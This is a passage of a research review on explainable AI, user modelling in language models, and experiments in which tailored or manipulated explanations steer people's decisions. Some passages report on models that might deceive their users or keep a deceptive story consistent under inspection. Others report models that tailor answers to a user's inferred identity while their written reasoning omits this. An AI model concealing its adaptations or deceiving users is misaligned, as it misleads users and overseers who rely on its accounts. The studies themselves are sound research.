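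The program makes these changes to the network's internal activity, not to the picture, so a fault-line doesn't guarantee that painting stripes on the dog would change the network's label for it. The researchers also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they had no automatic way to do it.

In a session, the user picks an image, such as the goat, and chooses "sheep" from a menu of alternatives. The program tells her that the network labeled the image "goat" because the animal has a beard and horns but no wool. It then asks her which features affect the network's output.

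The user model determines which alternatives appear in the menu. If the network has labelled a picture "woman", a user who trusts it to recognise people but not to tell women from men should see the comparison with "man", while a user who doubts that it can recognise people at all should see the comparison with "deer". The program learned to make this choice from sessions with 15 people, with rewards for correct answers and short dialogues. But it relies mainly on a record of which labels have already come up, which contains far less information than a list of the user's beliefs would.

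To test the explanations, the researchers showed people 25 images with the network's labels, then asked them to predict its labels for eight new images without help. Each group had either 12 non-experts or five people with experience in computer vision.

| Explanation | Non-experts' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM maps | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
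| Counterfactual changes to image regions | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines without the user model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines with the user model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the fault-lines. The user model added 3 points for non-experts and 4 for experts. If the scores are the share of correct predictions, those gains amount to about three predictions out of 96 for non-experts and fewer than two out of 40 for experts. The paper also reports a spread of about one point for both bottom-row scores, which is hard to reconcile with a test where one answer changes a person's score by 12.5 points.

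Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other networks, with groups of four non-experts or two experts. The user model helped in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. This is mildly encouraging, but the groups were too small to show that it helps much. In a separate experiment with repeated sessions, people's scores showed no significant rise after the fifth session.

### A proposal for models that teach their users

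CX-ToM can discuss only a narrow set of questions. Language models can discuss almost anything, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that they use this ability to help people understand them. It is a proposal without experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. Agentic interpretability has three properties:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the user to ask the right question.
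- Multi-turn interaction: the user's understanding develops over a long conversation.
- A mutual mental model: the model represents what the user knows and misunderstands, while she builds up her own picture of the model.

A model can represent the user implicitly, as when it takes into account her earlier remark that she knows nothing about gravitational waves, or explicitly, as in a written map of what she understands. The paper argues that a model with neither representation has to guess what she needs or explain far too much.

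The paper contrasts agentic interpretability with "inspective" interpretability, which includes feature attribution and circuit tracing. In inspective work, researchers examine a network that takes no part in explaining itself, and they usually produce something fixed, such as a heatmap, that everyone can check. Agentic interpretability depends on the model's cooperation, and each user has a different conversation. For example, a language-model version of AlphaZero might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles slightly too hard for that player to solve alone.

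The paper concedes that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool when a model might deceive its user, and that inspective methods are better for high-stakes safety work. But it argued in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use that period to catch up.

It also suggests "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. This approach needs inspective tools that can expose a false story, but circuit tracing often fails to explain even ordinary answers.

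A cooperative model may also be wrong about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models' self-reports did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than small models' self-reports did. The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that models don't know why they behave as they do, but suggests that a user and a model might find out together, for instance by testing what the model does in hypothetical cases.

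Conversations can leave out important behaviour, and the paper itself describes them as an inefficient way to get a complete account. They also leave no fixed record for other people to examine. The suggested remedy is for the model to write a summary at the end, which the user can check and improve. Others could then discuss the summary, though it could repeat any errors in the conversation.

Evaluation is harder still, because the user's replies help determine the explanation. The paper calls this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Researchers can't give two people the same explanation and compare the results if each person's questions change the rest of the explanation. The paper recommends using language models as stand-ins for users during development, then testing whether real people can predict the model's behavior or improve the model. The stand-ins need checking too, since Hong and Roth's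 simulated users were poor substitutes for real people.

### What language models infer about their users

Language models already represent some facts about the people they talk to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for these representations in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write conversations with imaginary users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. They added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to each conversation and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained linear probes to estimate each attribute from this activity. The probes used logistic regression, the method Lai and colleagues used to predict which words a user would find relevant. The best probes were correct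 for 94% to 98% of the imaginary users held out from training.

The researchers could also change the model's advice and what it presented as fact by pushing its activity towards its representation of a different kind of user. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers made it represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

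They then built a dashboard that displayed these estimates beside the chat and let people change them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

One man who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day trip after changing his status to low. A woman found she got better answers after setting her gender to male. Participants rated their desire to see the estimates 6.11 out of 7 on average, though some found them uncomfortable. Most were students or researchers, so other people might react differently.

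The dashboard is an explanation that users can test. Someone who suspects the model has treated her as poor can change that setting and ask again.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied how stereotypes affect these representations. They ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three open models, in which users mentioned particular foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. All three models inferred demographic details from stereotyped topics when the user had given none. For some groups, the models followed the stereotype even when the user had stated otherwise. Gemma 2 9B, for example, treated a man as a woman after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design. Pushing the model's activity towards the identity he had stated helped correct this.

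Scripted cues may not show what models infer from ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on such cues in three open models. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.98 on similar scripts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

Their own method starts from natural conversations. It compresses the model's activity into 128 numbers and passes them to a copy of the model that does not receive the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the copy answers multiple-choice questions about the user as the original would. The copy has no other information about the user, so the numbers must contain whatever it needs to answer the questions.

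Editing these numbers changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% when the researchers edited the uncompressed activity. The edits were imprecise, because answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Changing the user's apparent intent affected how often the model refused requests.

The average of all the representations describes a default user: male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. The models were highly confident only that the user was well-intentioned. Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably shaped this default.

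Users may not learn about these inferences from the model. Holmov and colleagues cite research in which frontier models changed their behaviour to suit a user's inferred identity but rarely mentioned doing so. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning can also omit that the model has adopted a user's inferred preferences. The paper adds that some adaptation is appropriate, such as matching the level of detail to the user's stated expertise.

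Most of these representations concern who the user is, but tailoring an explanation requires knowing what she believes about the model, which may be much harder to infer. A model might guess a user's education correctly and still miss the misunderstanding that prompted her question. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that users' thoughts differ from their messages and are difficult for language models to infer.

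### Better conversation without a model of beliefs

Conversation can help people even when the system doesn't model their beliefs. TalkToModel, released in 2023, translates questions about a classifier into a fixed grammar and answers them by filling in templates. The system can fail to identify what "it" refers to in a follow-up question. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grammar and templates with a language model of eight billion parameters.

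SimXAI reads the question and the dialogue so far, then chooses one of 11 functions, such as explaining why the classifier did not give an expected label. If a necessary detail is missing, SimXAI looks for it in the dialogue or asks the user. It then runs the function and puts the result into words.

Thirty people recruited online used both systems to answer multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier. The classifier and explanation methods were the same for both, so the differences came from the conversation.

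| | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Time spent chatting | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Preferred overall | 16.7% | 80.0% |

The improvement is large, but people could find the answers in the information the systems gave them. The study therefore shows that SimXAI helped people get information, but not that they could predict the classifier's output on new cases without it.

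SimXAI also introduces a new source of error, because its replies can include claims that its functions' output doesn't support. In two tests, the output fully supported 93.6% and 91.5% of replies. TalkToModel's templates make such errors less likely. Nguyen and colleagues stress that these tests do not check whether the functions describe the classifier faithfully. A reply can report a SHAP weight accurately and still mislead the user if the weight gives the wrong idea of what would happen when a feature changes.

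### The explanation people like and the one that helps

A system that adapts to its users needs to know what they are trying to achieve. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people direct a simulated self-driving car through a small city. At each junction, a program recommended a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of its recommendations were wrong. Participants had learned to spot these by looking for irrelevant factors in the explanation, such as the weather.

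In the first study, 30 people used all three formats. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees took longest to read, but people using them were less likely to make one mistake after another. The researchers found no sign that people did best with the format they preferred.

For the second study, with 60 people, they built a system that balances preference and performance. At each junction it picks a format at random, using the probabilities

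d_B = λd_P + (1 − λ)d_T.

d_P favours formats the user has liked, and d_T favours those with which she has made fewer mistakes. A neural network that adjusts to each user predicts which way she will turn. λ is the network's confidence in that prediction if the predicted turn is the right one, and one minus that confidence if it is a mistake.

Suppose a user dislikes decision trees but does well with them, so d_P gives trees a probability of 10% and d_T gives them 60%. If the network predicts with 80% confidence that she will turn correctly, she has a 20% chance of seeing a tree. If it predicts with 80% confidence that she will turn the wrong way, the chance rises to 50%.

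When the system followed only their preferences, people gave more positive feedback during the drive, but they also accepted more wrong recommendations and took longer routes than with the balanced system. Several people who got formats they had asked not to see still felt that the system respected their preferences, apparently because they were making progress.

The balanced system did not do significantly better than one that considered only performance, or one that gave everyone sentences. But each participant compared it with just one alternative, so if the groups were equal, each comparison had only about 15 people and could easily have missed a difference. The balanced system's practical advantage is that a designer doesn't need to find the best format for a task in advance.

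The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the system adapted only their format. It also needed data on the correct turn to set λ and count mistakes. A navigation program with this information could simply recommend the correct turn, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be hard to get outside a simulation.

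## When explanations agree or clash with users' beliefs: evidence on steering

People may accept advice more readily when it comes with reasons they already believe, whether or not the advice is good. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this by changing the explanations of an AI's predictions while leaving the predictions alone. (This is a different Yang from the one who worked on Bayesian Teaching.)

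### Mixing the user's weights into the AI's

The 167 participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. In the main part of the experiment, participants made 50 decisions. Each time they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The explanation displayed the weights

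v(α) = α v_user + (1 − α) v_AI,

where v_AI stands for the AI's weights, v_user for the participant's own, and α for the strength of the alignment. When α is 0, the display shows the AI's criteria. When α is 1, it presents the participant's own criteria as if they were the AI's. Participants saw ten explanations at each of five settings from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not mention the mixing until afterwards.

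Subtracting v_AI from both sides shows how far the display departs from the truth:

v(α) − v_AI = α (v_user − v_AI).

The error grows with α and with the difference between the user's criteria and the AI's. The explanation is therefore almost accurate for a user whose criteria are already close to the AI's, but very inaccurate for one who badly misunderstands the AI.

Suppose an AI predicts that a woman earns over $50,000 a year because she works long hours and has a degree. It gives her hours a weight of 0.8 and her degree 0.2, while the user would reverse those weights. We then ask the user, who has only the displayed weights to go by, what the AI would predict if the woman had no degree, so that the 0.2 counted against her. The AI's total would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is positive, so it would still predict a high income.

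| α | Weight shown for hours | Weight shown for degree | Total without a degree, from the display | User expects the AI to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | High income |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.30 | High income |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Can't tell |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.30 | Low income |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 | Low income |

All five displays support the AI's original prediction, so nothing looks wrong. But at 0.75 and above, the explanation leads the user to a false prediction about the changed case.

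The experiment had three tasks: predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want to date a person again. In the income task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher. In the dating task, agreement rose even at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but participants reported more trust and satisfaction, especially when α was 0.75 or higher.

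Agreeing with the AI more often is not always a mistake, since the AI may be right, but these participants had no better reason to agree. The predictions were the same at every setting, and the mixing added only the participant's own criteria to the explanation.

Yang and colleagues think people remained cautious in the reoffending task because the stakes were high, but the tasks also differed in other ways that could explain the caution instead. The rise in trust is still worrying, because it came from explanations that had become less accurate. Yang and colleagues also report that alignment made participants more alike in how susceptible they were to the AI's influence.

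After the experiment, the researchers revealed the mixing and asked participants for their opinions of it. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations in this way, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept the practice for subjective decisions, but they still wanted to know about it.

### Steering for better or worse

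Lai and colleagues tested selective explanations, which grey out some of the weights but leave their values unaltered. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) went further. They trained a model on people's past decisions to predict how people would respond to an explanation, then used it to choose which weights to display. The displayed weights had to favour the AI's prediction, whether or not they described how the AI had reached it.

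When the researchers used this method to improve decisions, people were more accurate in three of four tasks than those who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. Using it to bias people against particular groups made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. Participants rated both kinds of manipulated explanation about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones. The gains in accuracy are therefore not evidence that people understood the AI better, and users could not easily have told the helpful manipulation from the harmful one.

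Tailoring can also influence people without falsifying anything. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, chosen to be about equally good investments, then discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI a ranking to argue for. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their demographic details and values, without changing its recommendation or evidence.

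Of the participants who heard tailored arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. With tailoring, participants felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. Matching the AI's way of speaking to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on the rankings.

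This experiment tested arguments about stocks, not explanations of how an AI works, and participants who changed their rankings were not making an error. But it shows that people's behavior can change without their ratings reflecting it. In Yang and colleagues' reoffending task, people's ratings changed but their decisions did not. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed the effect in the stock experiment and seen an apparent improvement in the reoffending task.

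### X-Selector: choosing explanations to guide a decision

Some researchers deliberately steer people, hoping to improve their decisions. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) presents X-Selector, which predicts how each possible set of explanations would affect a user's decision and shows the set that should bring it closest to the AI's.

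X-Selector was tested in a simulated stock market, where participants traded one company's shares for 60 days with three million virtual yen. Each day, a network estimated how likely the price was to rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2%, or do neither. For each of these three outcomes, the system had a saliency map and two supporting sentences, making nine explanations in all. X-Selector could show any combination of these, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

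X-Selector picks the combination x that minimises

| E[d_user | c, x] − E[d_AI | c] |,

where d_user is the order the user will place, d_AI is the order the AI suggests, and E means the expected value. The context c includes the network's prediction, how much money the user has gained or lost, and the order she planned before seeing any help. A user model, trained on earlier participants' trades, estimates the first term. A separate program, trained to make money from the network's predictions, supplies the second.

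Suppose the AI suggests buying 300 shares. The user model predicts that the user will buy 100 if she sees all nine explanations, 250 if she sees only the map for a price rise, and 450 if she sees that map and both sentences predicting a rise. X-Selector shows only the map because 250 is closest to the AI's suggestion. It leaves out the two sentences because, according to the user model, adding them would lead her to buy 150 more shares than the AI suggests.

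Fukuchi and Yamada ran the simulation on two periods of real prices. In the first, the network was right 75% of the time. The 39 people who used X-Selector followed the AI's suggestions more closely, and generally made more money, than people who saw every explanation or only those for the most likely outcome. In the second, the network was right 33.3% of the time, no better than chance. The 35 people who used X-Selector did not follow the suggestions more closely, and they did worse than people who saw every explanation.

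The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the participants may have affected the results. The user model's predictions also correlated only moderately (0.43) with people's trades. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people in the second period may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and decided not to follow it. If so, they were still free to resist, but resisting did not help them, since how closely they followed the AI had almost no relation to how much money they ended up with.

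### DynEmph and the case for nudging

A second system, DynEmph, presents every explanation but varies the emphasis. In *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), a small robot reads the explanations aloud. To emphasise one, it raises its voice, swings its arm and lights up the area around its eyes. DynEmph chooses which ones to emphasise with a rule similar to X-Selector's.

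Participants started with one million virtual yen and traded for 45 days. The researchers tested DynEmph both with suggestions from a trained program and with ideal suggestions based on the next day's actual price.

| What the robot emphasised | Participants | Average gain in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 7,900 |
| Explanations for the most likely outcome | 37 | 8,700 |
| Explanations picked at random, favouring likelier outcomes | 88 | 15,200 |
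| DynEmph's choice, with a trained program's suggestions | 51 | 11,400 |
| DynEmph's choice, with ideal suggestions | 53 | 26,300 |

The practical version did slightly worse than random emphasis. The ideal version did best, but people's results varied so widely that even its lead over random emphasis could be due to chance. The trained program would have made about 90,000 yen trading on its own, so the robot gave people little of the program's advantage.

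Fukuchi and Yamada call this general approach Nudge-XAI. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), they sorted the 51 people who had used the practical version into four groups by how they traded:

- Sixteen "AI-aligned" people followed the suggestions most closely and made the most money.
- Ten "cautious" people traded little and came second.
- Fourteen "delayed" people broadly followed the suggestions, but reacted too slowly when the AI suddenly wanted to sell.
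- Eleven "contrarian" people tended to do the opposite of what the AI suggested in the first half, and did worst.

They base their case for nudging on libertarian paternalism, the idea that one can guide people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose. A nudged user still makes the decision and can refuse to follow the AI when it is wrong. They cite the variety in people's trading as evidence that DynEmph preserved this freedom.

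Fukuchi and Yamada also acknowledge that a nudge may be too weak when someone has to act quickly, that repeated emphasis may make people distrust the robot and do the opposite, and that nudging might hold back people who would have done better on their own. They suggest adjusting the strength of the nudge to the user and weakening it when the AI is less confident.

The variety in people's trading is weak evidence that they made a free choice about the AI's advice. Neither system showed users the order it was steering them towards, so they could not knowingly accept or reject it. The explanations were about the price prediction rather than the source of that advice, so nothing the robot read out explained why it was waving its arm. Their emphasis, however, served the plan of the trading program, which sometimes suggested buying even when a price rise was not the most likely outcome.

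GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the sentences by looking at the price chart and arguing for each outcome in turn. Its arguments may have been sensible, but they were not based on how the network made its prediction. These experiments are therefore better evidence about guiding people's decisions than about helping them understand a model.

### When the explanation contradicts the user

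Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied the opposite situation, in which an explanation conflicts with people's existing beliefs. They ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors judge whether newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for a year or more.

An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees and is not a deep network, rated each person's risk of staying unemployed as low, medium or high. The researchers assigned three job centres to each of two versions of the system. The 77 counsellors using one version saw the risk rating and a numerical score, and the 79 using the other also saw six features that SHAP had identified as important. All the counsellors could keep the model's rating or replace it with their own. The trial ran from October 2019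 to June 2020, and in December 2021 the researchers checked who had stayed unemployed.

To find a conflicting belief, the researchers looked at the counsellors who received no explanations. College education was the only feature on which these counsellors and the model clearly disagreed. The counsellors tended to lower the model's rating for people with a college education, which suggests that they thought it reduced the risk of long-term unemployment. But the model was more likely to predict long-term unemployment for these people.

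The researchers then analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. They estimated

accuracy = γ₀ + γ₁E + γ₂C + γ₃(E × C) + γ₄R,

with a further adjustment for the time of year. Accuracy is 1 if the counsellor's final assessment was correct and 0 if not. E is 1 if the counsellor's group received explanations. C is 1 if college education was among the six features in the explanation, or would have been for a counsellor who didn't receive one. R is the model's risk score, which allows for some cases being easier than others.

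When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without (estimated γ₁ = −0.035). Including college education in the explanation added 10.4 points to this loss (estimated γ₃ = −0.104), for a total of 13.9 points.

With only three centres in each group, the 3.5 points might come from some other difference between the centres. Such a difference is less likely to explain the extra 10.4 points, because a centre that was worse overall would have done worse on both kinds of case. But a centre could have had particular trouble with graduates, and six centres are too few to rule this out. The researchers also inferred the belief about college education from the counsellors' average behaviour, so some counsellors may not have held it.

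Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating. The extra loss was about 21.5 points in those cases, compared with a statistically insignificant 4.9 points where they kept the rating. The explanation may have affected which ratings they changed, so this comparison needs some caution. Seeing college education in the explanation also made counsellors more confident when they kept the rating and less confident when they changed it.

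Wan and colleagues think the explanation made the disagreement more noticeable. A counsellor who sees that a college education has raised someone's risk may concentrate on that claim and neglect other facts about the person. She may then treat that feature as a much more important cause than it is, which the researchers call causal overattribution. Resolving the conflict may also take mental effort. The results fit this account, but the study did not measure what counsellors paid attention to.

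SHAP's format may have contributed to the problem. It shows that a feature raised the model's score for this person, but not why the model learned to use the feature that way. Without that reason, a counsellor who has seen graduates find work quickly may think the explanation is wrong. Hiding the explanation might improve her decisions, but she would not know that the model counts a college education against people.

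Wan and colleagues would rather have counsellors learn how the model was trained and why it might associate college education with unemployment, and have the system take account of what counsellors believe. They also want counsellors to be able to dispute the model's predictions and find out later whether their own judgement or the prediction was right. Counsellors in this trial received no such feedback, and the researchers did not test these proposals. They add that disagreement could improve decisions where people have useful information that the model lacks.

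### Explanations that nobody has tailored

Language models can influence people even when the models' explanations aren't fitted to the user. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

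| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

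The researchers call the last column "false trust". The table only partly supports their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the model's reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

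Arguments for and against the answer led to the lowest false trust and the fewest wrong answers accepted. But each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point improvement over no explanation is only about seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

People found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning the AI wrote before answering. But a different model, which had played no part in producing the answers, wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing them.

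The type of task may also matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students visual puzzles and logic questions with help from AIs that were right 60% of the time. They measured error recovery, or how often students rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

On the visual puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of errors when they saw a language model's explanation and 37.5% when they saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. Each group had only 20 people, and neither recovery (p = 0.055) nor overall accuracy differed significantly across the types of help. In a smaller study with similar puzzles, 27 people became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

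On the logic questions, language-model explanations helped a great deal.

| Logic questions | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Accepted right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Recovered from wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Only the people given explanations beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easier to check against a written argument than against a pattern of shapes. But the two experiments used different AIs, so we can't tell whether the task made the difference. Even on the logic questions, people who read the explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.
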